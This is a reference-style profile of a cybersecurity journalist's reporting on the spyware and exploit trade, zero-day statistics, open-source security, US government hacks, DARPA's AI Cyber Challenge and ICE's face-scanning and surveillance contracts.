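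This is the best supported of the three 2021 investigations, because a court filing independently established that an American company had made the sale, so the sources only had to supply its name. Nobody accused Accuvant of breaking the law. It had worked with large American military contractors, and AppleInsider's *US company tied to iPhone hacking tool deployed by UAE in 2016*, citing O'Neill's report, noted that it had sold the same exploit to several customers. 9to5Mac reported that the UAE's hackers used the exploit in 2016 and 2017, until an Apple update blocked it. O'Neill wrote about the exploit trade again at Bloomberg News in 2025.

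### NSO Group

The best-known seller of commercial spyware is the Israeli company NSO Group, whose Pegasus program takes over phones. Its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, gave O'Neill a rare interview about ten years after co-founding the company, for MIT Technology Review's *The man who built a spyware empire*. Hulio described an industry full of companies trying to avoid scrutiny, discussed how they might be more transparent, and called speaking out the "most important thing the industry can do now".

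The magazine followed NSO closely as the company's position worsened in late 2021, although O'Neill's byline on its two main stories from that period is unconfirmed. On 23 November it reported that French officials had been in the final stages of negotiating to buy Pegasus that July, according to people familiar with the deal. Then accusations emerged that Pegasus had been used to target French politicians, including President Emmanuel Macron, and the talks collapsed a few days before the planned sale. The blog Climateer Investing reprinted much of the story.

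After publication, France's foreign ministry denied that it had been in the process of buying NSO's tools, and the magazine added the denial to the story. Neither side published a document, so the question is unsettled. NSO had not responded by the time of publication. According to Middle East Eye's *Pegasus*, NSO usually said that it does not operate the spyware, will not identify its customers and cannot see their data.

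The United States had meanwhile put NSO on its "entity list", which severely restricts trade between Americans and the companies on it. Employees told the magazine anonymously that they feared for NSO's survival. NSO executives had asked the Israeli government to intervene with Washington, but Israeli officials replied that the Americans weren't discussing the decision with them either.

*The hacker-for-hire industry is now too big to fail* (2021), published in MIT Technology Review on 28 December, argued that the end of NSO would not make much difference. An earlier scandal had ruined the Italian spyware seller Hacking Team, which then rebranded and sold the same products. Facebook had just reported that seven hacking firms, not including NSO, had targeted about 50,000 people on its platforms. Countries without enough skilled hackers, such as the oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf, still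 had the money to hire some. James Shires, a researcher at Leiden University, agreed that the fall of Hacking Team had changed nothing fundamental, but he thought the industry could change "radically" if investors decided that such companies were bad investments.

O'Neill made a similar argument under his own name in a story that the Italian edition published on 28 June 2022. Its headline said that NSO might disappear but everything would stay the same. At the time, the American defence contractor L3Harris was negotiating to buy some or all of NSO. A senior White House official warned that a deal would raise "serious counterintelligence and security concerns", according to Access Now's *Stop the deal* (2022), and L3Harris ended the talks on 10 July.

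### Counting zero-days

The magazine also reported in September 2021 that researchers had found at least 66 zero-day exploits in use that year, almost twice the total for 2020 and more than in any earlier year on record, according to the extract in Slashdot's *2021 Has Broken the Record For Zero-Day Hacking Attacks* (2021). Jared Semrau of the security company FireEye Mandiant suspected that China was responsible for nine of them, according to Schneier's *The Proliferation of Zero-days* (2021). O'Neill's byline on this story is unconfirmed too, but zero-days were a recurring subject of his investigations that year.

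*‘Zero-Day’ Hacks Hit Record in 2021, Google Researchers Say* (Insurance Journal, 2022) reported that Google's Project Zero later counted 58 zero-days for all of 2021, up from 25 in 2020 and 21 in 2019. The total is lower than the magazine's partial count for the same year, probably because Google included only flaws in major companies' products. Both counts roughly doubled in a year. However, they include only attacks that someone noticed, and experts quoted in the magazine's story said that defenders had also become better at detecting them, as NDTV (2021) pointed out. The figures therefore can't show how much of the rise came from more hacking.

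### Open-source software and the Linux kernel

Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. Its weaknesses became front-page news in December 2021 because of a flaw in Log4J, a free tool that records activity inside other programs, including Apple's iCloud and Twitter. The magazine's *The internet runs on free open-source software. Who pays to fix it?* (2021) reported that billions of machines were at risk and that critics were attacking the few volunteers trying to repair the tool. O'Neill's byline on this article is again unconfirmed. Log4J's founder, Ceki Gülcü, complained of a "weird imbalance" in which companies profit from such work and give nothing back, according to the extract published by UMBC.

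In March 2022 O'Neill wrote about "protestware", open-source programs whose developers had inserted political protests into the code. That July he wrote about the Linux kernel in *The US military wants to understand the most important software on Earth*. The kernel controls how other software uses a computer's hardware. Nearly all cloud computing, billions of smartphones and the US military depend on it, but the military cannot easily check everybody who contributes code.

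He reported on SocialCyber, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agency was concerned about bugs, but also about the trust that open-source projects depend on. Contributors may never meet, and the volunteers in charge often judge them by reputation. DARPA's *SocialCyber* warns that a few individuals could use a social media campaign to disrupt a large community of developers. Some projects also don't publicly distinguish dangerous flaws from ordinary bugs, so an attacker who follows the discussion may learn of a dangerous flaw before it is fixed.

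DARPA's SocialCyber programme aimed to use AI to analyse source code together with developers' messages about it and related social media activity, so that it could detect hostile campaigns and help projects counter them. Route Fifty's *Protecting open source software by analyzing community behavior* (2021) reported that the agency also wanted early warning of projects at risk of stagnation or collapse. Maintainers already try to judge this risk with rules of thumb such as the "bus factor", the number of people a project could lose before work stopped. DARPA has since completed the programme, but its public description gives no results, so it is unclear how reliably the AI could tell a hostile contributor from a merely difficult one.

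## What has he reported at Bloomberg News?

O'Neill joined Bloomberg News after three years at MITRE and has mostly reported on hacks, often of the US government. He has also written about the exploit trade, an AI contest and, in early 2026, the surveillance of immigrants. The table lists his dated bylines. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, reprints many of the stories with their co-authors' names. Except for the guilty plea, the September and October dates come from these reprints, which can appear a few days after the originals. Bloomberg leaves co-authors off his author page, so stories marked with a dash may also have had co-authors.

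| Subject | Story | Date | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit trade | Director of a hacking-tools company charged with stealing secrets | 27 October 2025 | Chris Strohm |
| Exploit trade | Director's guilty plea | 29 October 2025 | Katrina Manson |
| Intrusions | Chinese spying on US technology and law firms | 25 September 2025 | – |
| Intrusions | Hacked Cisco firewalls in the US government | 30 September 2025 | – |
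| Intrusions | Theft of data on disaster and border agency staff | 1 October 2025 | Margi Murphy |
| Intrusions | Extortion of executives over Oracle software | 6 October 2025 | Margi Murphy |
| Intrusions | China's claim that the US stole $13 billion in Bitcoin | 12 November 2025 | Muyao Shen |
| Intrusions | Hacks of Ivy League universities | 25 November 2025 | Janet Lorin |
| Government defences | Firings at the disaster agency over security lapses | 2 September 2025 | – |
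| Government defences | Cuts to local election security support | 4 November 2025 | – |
| Government defences | Cuts to pay incentives at CISA | 3 December 2025 | – |
| AI | Interview about DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Mid-August 2025 | – |
| AI and immigration | Homeland Security's face-scanning app | 3 February 2026 | – |
| Immigration | Geo Group's surveillance work | 4 February 2026 | – |

### The executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker

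In 2021, O'Neill reported that Accuvant, an American company, had chosen to sell an exploit abroad. At Bloomberg, he covered an Atlantic Council study of how the US government buys zero-days, and then a case in which an executive stole exploits from one of the government's suppliers.

The executive was Peter Williams, a 39-year-old Australian who worked at Trenchant until August 2025. Trenchant develops hacking tools and belongs to L3Harris, the defence contractor that considered buying NSO Group in 2022. Williams pleaded guilty in a Washington federal court on 29 October 2025, O'Neill and Manson reported in a story that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025). His voice broke as he entered the plea, and he otherwise said little beyond "yes" and "no" during the one-hour hearing.

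According to prosecutors, Williams used his access to the company's secure network between 2022 and 2025 to steal at least eight exploit components, which the company was supposed to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for the promise of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department did not name the broker but said it openly advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government.

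Bloomberg's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) opens by putting the stolen trade secrets at $35 million. Prosecutors gave that figure as the company's losses, not the price Williams got, according to Lyngaas in CNN's report on the plea, *Former US defense contractor employee pleads guilty to selling hacking tools*. They sought $1.3 million in forfeiture from Williams, and court documents listed his home, seven bank and cryptocurrency accounts and 22 luxury and replica watches. Each charge carried up to ten years in prison.

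Williams's lawyer and L3Harris declined to comment. Lyngaas noted that court documents did not identify the company, but British business records listed Williams as Trenchant's former general manager.

O'Neill and Manson also asked two outsiders what the case meant for the industry. Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker, called it "a big black eye" for Trenchant. He questioned whether government customers could still trust the company, and whether the theft had exposed who bought particular exploits and for how much. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates hacking firms, wanted more oversight from Congress. He noted that a former NSO employee had allegedly stolen the company's source code in 2018 and tried to sell it.

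A theft like this can hurt the original buyer in two ways. An adversary gets a working hacking tool, and careless use of it may lead the maker of the targeted product to discover the flaw and fix it for everyone. The public record of the plea does not show whether either happened here.

### Break-ins, and the agency meant to prevent them

In late September 2025 O'Neill, citing a senior federal official, reported that hackers had compromised Cisco firewalls within the US government. According to the headline, hundreds were compromised. A firewall controls the traffic between a network and the internet, so an attacker who takes one over may be able to watch that traffic or move further into the network. That month he also wrote about suspected Chinese hackers stealing national security secrets from American technology companies and law firms.

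He also covered Microsoft's inquiry into a suspected leak from its early-warning programme. The programme gives security companies details of flaws before Microsoft publishes its fixes, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. A leak could give attackers those details before the fixes are out.

Two of his stories concern the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters. On 29 August 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced that she had fired two dozen FEMA employees, citing security lapses. A month later, O'Neill and Murphy reported that a hacker had had access to FEMA's networks for several months that year. The hacker stole data on staff at FEMA and Customs and Border Protection.

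Some of the other stories rest on claims by interested parties. The ransomware group extorting executives in October said it had taken their companies' data through Oracle's business software. In November, China's cybersecurity agency accused Washington of orchestrating the Bitcoin theft. O'Neill and his co-authors attributed both claims in their opening sentences.

O'Neill has covered CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and helps federal agencies, local governments and companies protect their systems. He reported that DHS had reassigned some of its staff to deportation work. On 4 November, election day in several states, he wrote about cuts to CISA's local election security support, and in December about cuts to pay incentives at the agency, described in the headline as "already weakened". Security specialists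 can usually earn more at private companies, so lower incentives make it harder for CISA to keep its remaining staff.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

O'Neill's most direct reporting on AI at Bloomberg is his interview with Trent Brunson, research and development director at the security company Trail of Bits. It appeared in mid-August 2025, a week after the company won $3 million and second place in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The aggregator Techmeme credited the interview to O'Neill in an entry that the blogger swadu (2025) reproduced.

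The two-year contest was about the security of open-source software, also the subject of O'Neill's 2022 story on the Linux kernel. Entrants had to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in such code without human help.

Trail of Bits (2025) described the rules and its own results the day after the awards. Forty-two competitors entered the semi-finals, and the seven finalists each received $2 million to improve their systems. The final had 48 challenges from 23 open-source code repositories. Systems scored points by finding a vulnerability, proving it existed and patching it correctly. The proof had to be an input that triggered the flaw, so vague warnings about suspicious code didn't count. Systems earned more points for speed and accuracy, and lost points for wrong patches.

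The company's system, Buttercup, builds on fuzzing, an older technique in which a program feeds another program unusual inputs until something breaks. Random inputs often fail the first check, much as a nonsense document fails to open, and never reach the code behind it. Buttercup therefore used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write inputs more likely to get through. Other tools mapped how the parts of the software called one another. Several AI agents then divided the work of writing a patch.

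Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. It triggered one flaw that the organisers had not planted. Trail of Bits said Buttercup was more than 90 percent accurate and that this probably decided second place, though DARPA had not yet released the data to test this. The company's own cost figures make this plausible. Dividing each team's spending by its cost per point gives about 219 points for Trail of Bits and 211 for Theori, which came third, so a few penalties could have reversed the order. The winner, Team Atlanta, was far ahead with about 393.

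Trail of Bits spent $39,600 on computing and language models for Buttercup, while Team Atlanta spent $103,300. Trail of Bits called this remarkable efficiency, although Theori spent less per point, $151 to Buttercup's $181. DARPA reported that teams spent about $152 per competition task and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Trail of Bits' table implies an average of more than $1,000 per team for each of the 48 challenges, so DARPA was presumably counting smaller tasks. Neither figure includes the year of engineering that the $2 million grants paid for.

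Most of the test flaws were artificial, which leaves some doubt about how well the systems would do on code not prepared for a contest. But every finalist also found at least one real vulnerability, and a competitor in an earlier round found one in SQLite3, a database program that DARPA says runs on billions of devices. Trail of Bits released Buttercup as open-source software that can run on a laptop. The company has since reported on its machine learning blog that the AI model GPT-5.5-Cyber took one day to build a fuzzing campaign for the program zlib, work that once took skilled researchers weeks.

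Attackers have AI too. In May 2026, Google said it had disrupted criminals who were using it to exploit a zero-day, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *‘It’s here’*. By November, federal officials thought a rush to patch AI-discovered flaws had probably contributed to major outages, according to Starks (2026) in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

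### Face scans and the search for immigrants

In February 2026 O'Neill published two stories in two days about the technology behind the Trump administration's deportation campaign. The first, Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), is about Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other DHS units use. According to federal records, the app draws on government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images. Agents were using the technology while detaining American protesters as well as people they suspected of being in the country illegally.

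An agent points a phone at somebody's face, and within moments the app can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* had earlier described this from ICE's user manuals. Face recognition software generally converts a photograph into a list of numbers that represents the face, then looks for the closest stored lists, so the result is a measure of likeness. A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also contains more strangers who look similar.

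404 Media's figure of 200 million images is a sixth of O'Neill's. The department may have connected more databases in the meantime, or O'Neill's figure may cover every image it stores and 404 Media's only those the app searched. Both figures are counts of images rather than people, and a frequent traveller could account for many of them.

The size of the database is weak evidence that the matches are right. WIRED found that same month that the app could not reliably verify people's identities, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which also records a letter from senators to ICE about it. Biometric Update reported that ICE later planned to give a face-scanning app to local police who help with immigration enforcement. ICE had more than 1,300 agreements with local agencies by early 2026, so officers might scan faces during ordinary traffic stops.

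The second story, Bloomberg's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group’s Surveillance Work* (2026), cited procurement records showing that Geo Group, a private prison company, had become ICE's largest contractor, with more than $800 million in business in 2025. Much of that was for prisons and detention centres, but in December Geo had won a two-year, $121 million contract to watch and locate suspected undocumented immigrants and report them to ICE. O'Neill presented this as part of a rapid shift towards selling surveillance.

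The Intercept (2025) had already revealed in December that ICE had hired Geo's subsidiary BI Incorporated to find immigrants at their homes and workplaces, under a programme it had uncovered in October. O'Neill's story added the scale of Geo's business with ICE. The tracking contract comes to about $60 million a year, which is small compared with the company's 2025 total.

When Geo announced the contract, its chairman, George Zoley, called it "a testament to the high-quality solutions BI has provided to ICE", in a statement quoted by The Jersey Vindicator. The company said the work included finding alternative addresses for people the government had not detained. Experts told The Jersey Vindicator that this would mean searching public records and other data. Critics objected to handing such surveillance to a private company, and one compared it to bounty hunting. The comparison is loose,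 because ICE, not Geo, makes the arrests.

### Remarks on social media, and his current post

O'Neill has said little about AI outside his stories. In May 2025, shortly before he joined Bloomberg, he posted about how easily he had spotted student work written by AI, though people who mark essays can't count the AI-written ones they miss. When he shared the face-scanning story on Mastodon, in a post copied on hackers.pub, he restated its main finding and gave no opinion of the technology.

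His latest known byline is the Geo Group story of 4 February 2026. In an August 2026 copy of his Bluesky profile on Flashes, he describes himself as a "Journalist at Bloomberg News in DC". This is weaker evidence that he remained at Bloomberg, because people do not always update their profiles when they change jobs, but it does confirm that Bloomberg employed him in Washington.
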